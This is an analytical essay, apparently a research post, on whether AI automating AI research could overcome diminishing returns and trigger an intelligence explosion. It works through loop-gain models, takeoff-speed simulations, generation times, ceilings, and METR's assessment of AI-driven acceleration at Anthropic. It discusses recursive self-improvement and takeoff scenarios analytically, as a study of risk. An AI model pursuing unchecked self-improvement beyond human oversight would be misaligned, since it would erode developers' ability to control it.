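Oil exploration is a useful check because it doesn't closely resemble any of the eight cases. Companies send sound waves into the ground and use computers to reconstruct the rock layers from the echoes. Thompson and colleagues found that each tenfold increase in BP's computing power was associated with a rise of 43 percentage points in the share of exploratory offshore wells that found oil, after allowing for a decline of 14 points a year as the easy sites ran out.

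Those two figures don't fit together well. BP's computing power grew by about 70 percent a year, so the estimated benefit of computing would add 10 points a year to the success rate. With the yearly decline included, the success rate would still fall by 4 points a year, enough to go from 80 percent to zero in twenty years. The regression probably can hardly separate the benefit of computing from the yearly decline, because computing grew so steadily that its logarithm is almost a straight line over time. When the researchers looked at changes in computing and success instead, the estimate halved to 22 points, and computing explained only 18 percent of the variation.

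BP was also the only one of four companies they could use. They dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data, and Chevron because its success rate kept jumping between 0 and 100 percent. So the result only weakly supports their suggestion that logarithmic returns extend to much of science and engineering. A success rate also can't exceed 100 percent, so it can rise by 43 points at most twice.

The computing may have been good value whatever the exact shape of the returns. Thompson and colleagues cite drilling success rates of 30 to 35 percent without three-dimensional maps of the rock and 70 percent with them. If an average offshore well costs $650 million, as they report, going from 35 to 70 percent would cut the drilling cost per successful well from about $1.9 billion to $0.9 billion.

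## Whether AI research by AI can overcome diminishing returns

In Jones's equation, a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress as ideas get harder to find. AI systems that do research might avoid this slowdown, because better AI would add to the research effort, and more research would produce better AI.

In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of these activities, so the machine could design an even better one, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

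Good's conclusion doesn't follow without a further premise about how much each improvement helps with the next. If the first machine designs one that is 10 percent better, that machine designs one that is 5 percent better, and the gain keeps halving, then every machine is better than its designer, but none is more than about 21 percent better than the first.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the question of returns on cognitive reinvestment. He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led, on average, to the release of k more. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows by itself if k is above one. He set out three positions people take on AI: k is below one and self-improvement fizzles; k is slightly above one, as in the world economy, and growth speeds up gradually; or k is far above one and an AI improves explosively.

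The argument that AI self-improvement will fizzle out starts from logarithmic returns. Most search problems are exponentially large, so an AI that invests work w in improving itself gains only log(w). If it adds this gain to the original work and tries again, it reaches log(w + log(w)), which is barely higher. With w = 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, its ability goes from 3 to about 3.001 and stays there.

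In his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, the AI researcher François Chollet argued that science already improves itself, because scientists use discoveries to build better tools for making more discoveries. Yet he said that exponentially growing effort has produced only roughly linear progress, because problems get harder and researchers in a growing field have more to learn and more trouble coordinating. He expected AI research to run into the same obstacles.

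Yudkowsky had already replied to arguments of this kind. He argued that all past technology came from human brains of essentially the same design. The inventors of farming and computers couldn't use their inventions to get bigger brains or faster neurons, but an AI could improve the hardware and algorithms it thinks with. He also pointed out that evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, though he called that comparison incredibly oversimplified. Evolution and engineering are so different that I wouldn't put much weight on the comparison.

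He argues more convincingly that growth has not followed a single law. Chess ratings rose linearly as computing power grew exponentially, but the speed of Intel's chips grew exponentially, and faster than the company's research spending. Picking one of these as the model for AI assumes an answer to whether AI research can overcome diminishing returns.

### Why the logarithm cancels

The fizzle argument relies on an unstated assumption that the work an AI can do equals its ability score. In Yudkowsky's sequence, an AI with an ability of 3 contributes 3 units of work to the next round. But ability in the sequence is on a logarithmic scale and work isn't, so there is no reason for one point of ability to equal one unit of work.

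The table repeats the calculation with two other exchange rates. Each round adds the AI's contribution to the original 1,000 units of work, and the AI's new ability is the logarithm of the total.

| Round | Ability if each point adds one unit of work | Ability if each point multiplies work by 10 | Ability if each point multiplies work by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.30 | 3.95 |
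| 3 | 3.00 | 3.48 | 5.15 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 3.60 | 6.70 |

Returns are logarithmic in all three columns. Ability stops rising almost immediately in the first column, rises forever but more and more slowly in the second, and rises by a larger amount each round in the third.

In general, let A be algorithmic efficiency, so that a developer with A = 2 needs half as much computation to train an equally good model as one with A = 1. Suppose ability is a × ln(A), and research productivity is e^(b × ability). The exponential then cancels the logarithm, and productivity is e^(ab × ln A) = A^(ab), which is a power law. Whether progress speeds up depends on the exponent ab, which we can't determine just from knowing that ability is logarithmic in A.

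The same issue arose with Altman's two claims about resources, intelligence and economic value. A sceptic must show both that intelligence rises only with the logarithm of effort and that research productivity doesn't rise exponentially with intelligence measured on that scale.

### Loop gain

Cunningham and colleagues turned this into something researchers can try to measure. They ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no growth in outside inputs such as human researchers or computing hardware, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. In their basic model, it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

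1. **Return to research.** How many times algorithmic efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. This is r from Jones's equation.
2. **Effort from ability.** The percentage by which research effort rises with each extra point of AI ability.
3. **Ability from efficiency.** How many points of ability a developer gains when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7).

The last two are b and a from the derivation above. The product of all three is the loop gain, which corresponds to k in the reactor.

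Cunningham and colleagues set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the number of researchers at leading companies and the computing power available for experiments have all roughly tripled each year. They set the third at 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The gain therefore exceeds one if each ECI point adds more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet this standard the upgrade alone would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

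Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9 percent, which makes the loop gain 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59.

The choice of ECI doesn't affect this result. If Epoch AI split every point into two, a given improvement in algorithms would bring 13 points instead of 6.5, but each point would add half as much to research effort, so the product would stay the same.

In the simplest version of Jones's equation, where λ and β both equal 1, A grows at a speed proportional to A^gain. The table shows what follows if A starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate that would triple it in a year, with human staff and hardware held fixed.

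| Year | A (gain 0.59) | ECI points gained | A (gain 1) | ECI points gained | A (gain 1.3) | ECI points gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 3 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 10.2 | 9 | 14.3 | 36 | 23 |
| 3 | 8.0 | 13.6 | 27 | 21.4 | 3.1 million | 97 |
| 5 | 18 | 18.7 | 243 | 35.7 | – | – |

With a gain of 0.59, progress slows but doesn't stop. ECI rises by 5.9 points in the first year and 3.4 in the third. With a gain of exactly 1, it rises by 7.1 points every year. With a gain of 1.3, both A and ECI become infinite shortly after the end of the third year, so the model must become inaccurate before then. The first-year figures are close enough that noisy data from that year could easily fit all three gains.

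### How solid the 9 percent is

Cunningham and colleagues got the 9 percent by comparing February 2025 with 2026. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its coding agent in February 2025, the evidence didn't clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. One influential study found that it slowed them down. By 2026, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point.

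Nearly all of this evidence is weak. The fourfold productivity figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely an overestimate. In a separate METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The fourfold figure also comes from users of one model, while the 16 points measure the progress of another.

Another problem is that research effort depends on computing power for experiments as well as on engineers' productivity. If a developer has chosen its mix of inputs sensibly, a 1 percent increase in one input raises research effort by about 1 percent times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of developing leading models. At that share, making researchers four times as productive would raise research effort by a factor of only about 1.6.

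The errors go in different directions. The 9 percent is an average over 16 points, and recent points have probably been worth more than early ones. Cunningham and colleagues note that going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption changed | Loop gain |
|---|---|
| None | 0.59 |
| Staff became twice as productive, not four times | 0.29 |
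| Labour is only a third of research effort | 0.19 |
| ECI slope from within model families (about 4.8, not 6.5) | 0.43 |
| All of the fourfold gain came from the last 8 ECI points | 1.2 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grew tenfold a year, not threefold | 1.2 |

The fifth row is an extreme case, but it shows that the current value can be above the threshold even when the average is well below it. The last row uses one of the higher published estimates of algorithmic progress. So the data can't rule out a gain above one. However, I think the adjustment for labour's share is the best justified of the five, and it lowers the estimate a lot.

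Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how research effort responds to ability without relying on self-reported productivity. Earlier research on the tradeoff between computation for training AI and computation for running it implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of an AI researcher. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect on research effort. That share would have to be at least half to reach the 15 percent threshold, and at the low end of the range even 100 percent would fall slightly short.

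No developer publishes the share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. But it may be changing quickly, since OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. The underlying estimates also date from 2023 and combine two studies of different tasks and models, so this is a rough check at best.

### If AI did all the research

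*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Jones's equation to derive when the growth rate would rise over time if AI no longer needed human help with research. If better software halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, the same computers can run twice as many, so research effort is proportional to A. Substituting A for the number of researchers in Jones's equation makes the speed of progress proportional to A^(1 + λ − β). The growth rate then rises over time if λ is greater than β, that is, if r is above 1.

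The derivation is less secure if better software makes AI researchers smarter instead of more numerous. It then requires the effective number of researchers to rise in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption Chan and colleagues call potentially questionable. A huge number of mediocre researchers might never match one genius, in which case gains in ability would be worth more than the model implies.

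Chan and colleagues cite estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. These values, all above 1, imply that AI research by AI would accelerate. But the 90 percent credible intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, and the first two include values well below 1.

The separate exponents are also odd. The average λ across the three subfields is 1.40, which would mean that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Jones's equation assumes that λ is at most 1. The ratio of λ to β may be more reliable than either exponent, but an implausible λ is still a reason for caution.

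Measuring the research effort is hard too. Ho and Whitfill counted the people who published papers in each subfield. Language model researchers also use ideas from other parts of AI, and if the number of people in those areas grew at a different rate, the estimate of r would be wrong. The output measure mostly leaves out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r too low. But computing power grew rapidly over the period, so some of the progress credited to researchers probably came from larger computers, which would make r too high.

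The loop gain can be below 1 even when r is above 1, because it also depends on how strongly research effort responds when algorithms improve. The fully automated model assumes that doubling A doubles research effort. With today's figures of 9 percent and 6.5 points, doubling A raises research effort by only about half, because people still do much of the work. If r is 1.4, the gain is about 0.8 today and would rise to 1.4 with full automation. The loop could therefore be too weak to sustain itself now and become strong enough later, without any change in how hard ideas are to find.

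### The need for experiments

Automated researchers would still have to test their ideas, and most tests involve training models. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research and development computing for the final training runs of its models and most of the rest for experiments.

The spending-share rule gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and computing for experiments the rest, eight times as much labour with the same computers only doubles research effort. With that labour share, the gain under full automation falls to a third of r. Ho and Whitfill's range of 1.2 to 1.9 becomes 0.4 to 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself. With an r of 1.4, labour's share would have to be above 71 percent for the gain to exceed one.

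| Situation | Extra research effort from 1% more algorithmic efficiency | Gain if r = 1 | Gain if r = 1.4 | Gain if r = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today, with labour a third of research | 0.19% | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Today, if staff productivity equals research effort | 0.59% | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Full automation, with labour a third of research | 0.33% | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Full automation, with no computing bottleneck | 1% | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.9 |

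The choice between the bottom two rows matters more than the exact value of r. But the spending-share rule describes small changes from the present mix of people and computers, and adding millions of AI researchers would be an enormous change. Their effect would depend on how easily reasoning can replace experiments. Labour could become more important as it becomes abundant if reasoning can replace most experiments, but if every idea needs its own test, extra researchers add nothing once all the computers are busy.

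In 2025, Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate whether labour can substitute for computing in AI research, using the way AI companies changed their mix of the two as relative prices changed. Their answer depended on how they modelled experiments. If the size of a useful experiment stays fixed, labour can substitute for computing and an intelligence explosion remains possible. If experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the two are strong complements and computing becomes a bottleneck.

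Better algorithms don't remove the second kind of bottleneck. Suppose a useful experiment takes 1 percent of the computation of a full training run, and a developer's computers can handle either one full run or 100 experiments a month. If algorithms become ten times as efficient, the developer can train a much better model in a month, but an experiment informative about that model still takes 1 percent of the month's computation, so the limit is still 100 experiments a month.

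Chan and colleagues consider the evidence on this point mixed. Small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. But researchers already extrapolate from small training runs with some success, as the scaling laws for language models show, and AI systems that do research might find better ways to extrapolate.

A direct test would give research teams random amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this but acknowledge that it would be expensive. A cheaper version would use AI labour in place of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

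In an experiment by METR, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. They found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 per 1 percent of extra speed, and the returns to spending on them diminished much more slowly. The agents seem to have found the easy improvements and then failed to find harder ones. This is only one task, and a better model might find improvements that these agents missed.

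### When only part of the work speeds up

AI may also accelerate some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary steps, where AI can improve only the second. If each step initially uses half the computation, making the second infinitely efficient only halves the total. The gain might be above one while AI is improving the second step, then collapse once the first step accounts for nearly all the computation, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

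Some improvements also have a fixed limit. If a program uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that.

The loop could also produce AI that is extremely good at improving algorithms but not at much else. The loop depends only on abilities that contribute to AI research, many of which can be tested quickly and automatically. Chan and colleagues contrast this with biology, where progress may depend more on slow and costly feedback from the real world. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore improve faster while medicine or manufacturing continues at something like its old pace, at least for a while.

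Extra money could make up for a weak research feedback loop. More capable AI brings in more revenue, which pays for more computers, and those make AI more capable. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, this effect adds to the gain from research. Starting from 0.59, the extra training computation alone would bring the total to one if a developer's budget grew by about 6 percent for each ECI point. Revenue at AI companies has roughly tripled each year, but investors still finance most of the spending, and nobody has measured how much of the revenue or investment is due to better models. This loop also depends on chip factories and power stations, so it is slower than one that needs only new software.

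### Which conclusions survive a change of scale

Whether progress is accelerating can depend on how we measure it. In the table of growth paths, with a loop gain of 0.59, A rises by 1.5 in the first year, 2.3 in the second and 3.3 in the third, which looks like acceleration, but the gains in ECI shrink over the same three years. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by defining acceleration as a rising *percentage* growth rate of A, which is the same as a rising number of ECI points per year.

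Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that one conclusion doesn't depend on this choice. If a measure of ability reaches infinity in finite time, so does its logarithm, because the logarithm also grows past every limit before the same date, though it passes each one later. After three years in the column with a gain of 1.3, A is over 30,000 times the number of ECI points gained, but the two become infinite at the same moment.

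So even if intelligence is "really" the logarithm of some faster-growing quantity, it could still explode in this mathematical sense, though the explosion might look much less dramatic until near the end.

The result does not extend to every change of scale. A percentage score, for example, can't go above 100 even if A becomes infinite. Ord also warns that unlimited algorithmic efficiency might not make an AI good at everything. Current training methods work best when a computer can check the answers, so an AI with unlimited effective compute could still be poor at tasks that nobody can reliably score.

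Measuring the loop gain today also cannot settle whether an explosion will happen, because the gain can change as AI improves. Suppose A grows at a speed of A × ln(A). The gain, calculated as before with λ and β equal to 1, is 1 + 1/ln(A), which is 1.43 when A is 10 and 1.07 when A is a million. The gain is always above one, so the growth rate keeps rising, but it falls towards one quickly enough that A never becomes infinite. Anyone who measured 1.43 and assumed it would stay constant would wrongly predict infinite ability by a definite date. A gain below one today does not rule out an explosion either, because the gain might rise when AI takes over the last research tasks that still need people.

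## How fast and how far a takeoff could go

A loop gain above one means that progress keeps speeding up, but it doesn't determine how fast progress gets or where it stops. Suppose AI made AI research ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant. Progress would no longer be accelerating, but developers would make as much of it each year as they used to make in ten. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives this as an example of progress that could be dangerous without an explosion.

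The danger is that other work might not speed up as much. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could help design both viruses and vaccines faster, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to make and administer every dose of a vaccine.

### The time one loop takes

The growth equations in the last section treat improvement as continuous. In practice, developers have to build an AI system before it can help design its successor, so progress comes in steps. Ord calls the time between steps the generation time and shows that it matters more than the size of each step.

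Suppose a system's capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If developers instead improve the system once a year and each improvement adds A², capability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million. This eventually outpaces any exponential, but A is finite on every date because only a finite number of improvements happen by then, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the time between improvements shrinks but never falls below some minimum.

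The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described in 1985 how ever-shorter doubling times could make computers infinitely fast in a finite time. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The times add up to four years, when speed would become infinite. The table compares this with a version in which no doubling can take less than a month.

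| Doubling | Months it takes | Total months | Months it takes, with a minimum of one | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 24 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 2nd | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 |
| 3rd | 6 | 42 | 6 | 42 |
| 5th | 1.5 | 46.5 | 1.5 | 46.5 |
| 7th | 0.4 | 47.6 | 1 | 48.5 |
| 10th | 0.05 | 47.95 | 1 | 51.5 |
| 20th | almost 0 | just under 48 | 1 | 61.5 |

With the minimum, computers are 64 times as fast after four years and about 260,000 times as fast after five. From then on, growth is an ordinary but extremely steep exponential.

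Ord proves that capability becomes infinite on a definite date only if the loop times add up to a finite total and capability has no upper limit. If both conditions hold, gaining one point of capability per loop is enough. Loops that take 1 year, then ½, then ⅓ and so on shrink too slowly. The first million take about 14 years, but the total time grows without limit.

He thinks loops are very unlikely to shrink to zero. Replacing the machines that print computer chips takes decades, and designing a better way to pretrain a model takes months. An AI might need only seconds to redesign the software that connects it to its tools, but that software is a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so the gains would probably run out quickly. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more optimistic about shorter loops, because better algorithms have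 historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. Such efficiency gains could shorten the loops many times over and still leave a minimum length.

A minimum generation time isn't very reassuring by itself. If each generation doubles capability, a three-month minimum allows 16-fold growth a year, and a one-month minimum allows 4,096-fold growth. Ord suggests that governments might require leading developers to report their generation times.

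### How soon progress could be ten times as fast

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published by Forethought, simulates what happens after AI takes over all AI research. Thirty AI systems replace each human researcher, each as capable as the person and thinking 30 times as fast, while the company's computing hardware stays fixed. The simulation draws four uncertain numbers at random, thousands of times if need be, and counts how often progress reaches a given speed:

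- **Initial speed-up:** software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.
- **Returns to research effort (r):** between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and falling as software approaches its limits.
- **Room for improvement:** 6 to 16 orders of magnitude of training efficiency.
- **Value of extra workers:** doubling the number working in parallel makes progress 1.1 to 1.5 times as fast.

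In 57 percent of the simulations, AI made at least three years of progress within one year, and in 18 percent it made at least ten. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace. In the model, half of that progress comes from hardware and half from software, so with hardware fixed, three years of progress takes six years' worth of software improvements.

Much of the speed comes from the initial jump. If software progress becomes eight times as fast, that is already enough to make overall progress four times as fast as it has been recently. The model assumes that software has been doubling every three months, meaning that the same computers could do the work of twice as many AI researchers, so the first doubling after the jump takes about 11 days. At the median values, the next doubling takes only 3 percent less time. To make three years of progress in one, AI research therefore mainly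 has to avoid slowing down after the jump.

The median r of 1.2 is a weak basis for predicting that progress will accelerate. The estimate starts at 1.4, the figure for computer vision. It rises to 4 to account for smarter models and improvements made after pretraining, then falls to 1.2 to account for fixed hardware and ideas running out. Each of these adjustments is larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1, the threshold for acceleration.

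Chan and colleagues predict that progress will be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Their calculation has no initial jump, so the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months, which is their estimate of the current doubling time. They set λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, which makes the growth rate proportional to A^0.39, and each doubling takes 24 percent less time than the one before. After eight or nine doublings, the growth rate is ten times as high, and a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. The prediction assumes that AI does all the research from the start, that r stays constant, and that computing and data never run short.

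The two calculations use similar values of r, but r alone doesn't determine how quickly progress accelerates. If λ were 0.6, Forethought's value, and β fell in proportion, r would be unchanged, but each doubling would take only 11 percent less time than the one before. Progress would then take about three years to become ten times faster. This longer estimate is easier to defend because Jones's equation doesn't allow a λ above 1.

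The time needed to train each new model is also a problem for the shorter estimate. By the ninth doubling, software quality would be doubling in about two weeks, but a training run for a leading model can take three months or more. Developers would have to improve models without fully retraining them, or put several doublings' worth of improvements into each run. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how much such processes would slow progress. When the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, added training runs to its forecasting model in 2026, the predicted takeoff became somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

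### Measurements from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how the company then invited METR to check.

METR's report of 5 November largely contradicts the August assessment. METR found that benchmark scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, and estimated the overall acceleration at about twofold, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and other causes account for a fifth of the increase, progress is about 1.6 times as fast as it would be without AI's contribution.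 KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR also said Anthropic's public August report understated the acceleration.

This finding calls for caution because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Salvaggio (2026) notes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the report appeared shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but a company seeking investors may benefit from a finding that its products are improving twice as fast.

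Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that AI was speeding up research, but that it was hard to say by how much. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster.

The evidence for a *sustained* acceleration also depends heavily on models that the public can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the released models alone would fit a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. Adding the unreleased models makes that explanation much less plausible. It also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had published with its model Haiku 5.5.

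Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that doubling overall progress requires much more than doubling researchers' productivity. If half of the earlier progress came from hardware, and hardware growth hasn't changed, software progress must have tripled for overall progress to double. If software progress rises only with the square root of researchers' productivity, because they still need computers for experiments, researchers would have to be nine times as productive to account for all of the increase.

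In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's speed-up isn't the same as the whole company's. In May, METR (2026) had made similar criticisms of a staff survey that Anthropic used in an earlier risk report.

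The amount of code merged is a less subjective measure. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code was as good and as concise as the old, this increase implies researchers became more than twice as productive under every standard economic model he tried. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions.

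There is fairly good evidence that AI has sped up progress at one leading company, but much less evidence that progress will keep accelerating. METR saw no major bottleneck likely to stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind several times about possible bottlenecks. Anthropic's researchers still used AI mainly as an assistant. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, says that people still set research priorities and judge results, and that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

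### Forecasts and a possible hardware slowdown

The AI Futures Project tries to predict when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. One of its methods extrapolates how much AI speeds up coding. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated a speed-up of 2x in mid-2026 and assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months. He expects the company to prefer keeping AI once the speed-up reaches 20x, so the excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 21 months. If the speed-up in mid-2026 was only 1.04x, roughly the lowest value he considers plausible, reaching 20x would take about 44 months.

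The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update moved the group's forecasts slightly earlier and estimated that AI was progressing at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*. Zvi, writing after METR's report, considers a twofold acceleration several months ahead of that scenario. The group's forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, with no deliberate slowdown.

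Computing power may not keep growing at its recent pace. Suppose ECI rises by 15 points a year, half from more training computation and half from better software. If computation stopped growing and software kept improving at the same rate, ECI would rise by 7.5 points a year. Progress would probably slow further, because researchers need computers for experiments and the remaining ideas get harder to find. But if AI also doubled the rate of software progress, ECI would still rise by 15 points a year.

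Steady growth in ECI could therefore mean that nothing had changed, or that AI was making up for the missing hardware. Telling these apart would require data on computing power and research effort as well as test scores. Conversely, a temporary increase in spending can look like acceleration. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the length of tasks AI can complete now grows about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing and developers can no longer scale it up so cheaply.

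### Where progress might stop

Ord lists several possible ceilings. The best possible neural network might be far worse than another kind of program running on the same computer, and the best possible silicon chip might be far below the limits of physics. AI could also lack data on skills that people rarely write down. An intelligence explosion could stop at any of these ceilings, well short of perfect reasoning, and two explosions could stop at different levels.

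Forethought gets its range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude by comparing AI training with human learning. A person's lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 calculations. The simulation assumes that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 calculations to train, so matching human efficiency would save around four orders of magnitude, or between two and six given the uncertainty.

The other 4 to 10 orders of magnitude come from improving on human learning. For example, a brain has around 10^14 connections but receives only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years, at one per second. If brains resemble language models in this respect, an AI could learn the same things with much less computation by training a smaller network on more data.

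These estimates involve a lot of guesswork. The largest comparable past gain Forethought found was two orders of magnitude in three years, for models matching GPT-2. At the speculative rate of 50 IQ points per order of magnitude, the full range would be worth 300 to 800 points, which is better evidence that the scale is weak than it is a guide to future AI.

François Chollet argued in March 2026 that intelligence has an upper bound, in a passage the economist Noah Smith reproduces on his blog Noahpinion. Chollet describes intelligence as a conversion ratio, and compares improving it to "making the ball rounder" rather than building a taller tower. Once a ball is nearly round, further polishing hardly changes it. He thinks smart people are already fairly close to the optimum, and that they can get many of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, by using tools.

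If a person already extracts 80 percent of the useful information from some evidence, a perfect reasoner can extract at most 25 percent more. People may be that close to the limit in forecasting elections, where much of the error could be unavoidable, but the best chess programs are rated hundreds of Elo points above the best human players. Chollet's argument is therefore more convincing for some tasks than for others, and we can't assume that people are near the limit just because nobody has done better yet.

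Smith accepts that Chollet may be right about individual intelligence, but argues that AI could still transform the economy. Companies can run as many copies of an AI as their computers allow, whereas the number of people depends on birth rates. An AI can also handle far more data at once than a person can. Smith's example is the German company Zeiss, whose precision mirrors depend on small techniques spread among many employees, none of whom knows them all. An AI that watched everyone at work might learn the whole process. He also suggests that some natural patterns may be too complicated for one person to understand or explain to a colleague, so even a large team with good tools couldn't use them.

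### Copies, speed and increasing returns

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run AI equivalent to 20 million researchers. They divide the number of tokens OpenAI could generate in a day, about 10^13, by the number an AI used on tasks that take a researcher up to a working day, about 500,000. The estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of ten, and it assumes that AI able to match human experts would need no more computing power to run than current models.

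Forethought's median assumption is that the speed of software progress rises as the 0.3 power of the number of researchers working in parallel, so 10,000 times as many researchers would make it only about 16 times as fast. Increasing researchers' thinking speed helps more than adding researchers, because a researcher who thinks faster can use each result before starting the next task, while a larger team may do the same work twice. In the same model, progress is 2.8 times as fast with 30 times as many researchers, and 5.5 times as fast if the researchers think 30 times as fast instead.

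Epoch AI argues that AI could have increasing returns for the economy as a whole, because a company trains a model once and can then run any number of copies. Let T be the computation used to train the model and I the computation used to run it. Doubling I doubles the output, since twice as many copies do twice as much work. More training lets each copy do the same work with less computation. If multiplying T by ten allows I to fall by a factor of 10^c without reducing output, then output is proportional to I × T^c.

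Epoch AI's earlier research suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, doubling both kinds of computation would quadruple the output, and increasing both tenfold would raise it a hundredfold. Such growth in output is compatible with logarithmic returns to training, as with Altman's two claims about intelligence and its value.

Epoch AI extends this to a simplified economy in which AI makes its own chips. More chips allow both better AI models and more copies of them, so growth accelerates. The economic model ignores chips wearing out and assumes that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers. It also sets no minimum time for chips to produce more chips, though a new chip factory takes years to build.

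The tradeoff between training and running a model usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and more training probably stops helping with any particular task at some point. If Chollet is right, some tasks may reach that point soon after AI matches the best people. Then c would fall to zero for those tasks and the increasing returns would end. But twice as many copies could still do twice as much work, unless they ran out of data, customers or physical equipment.
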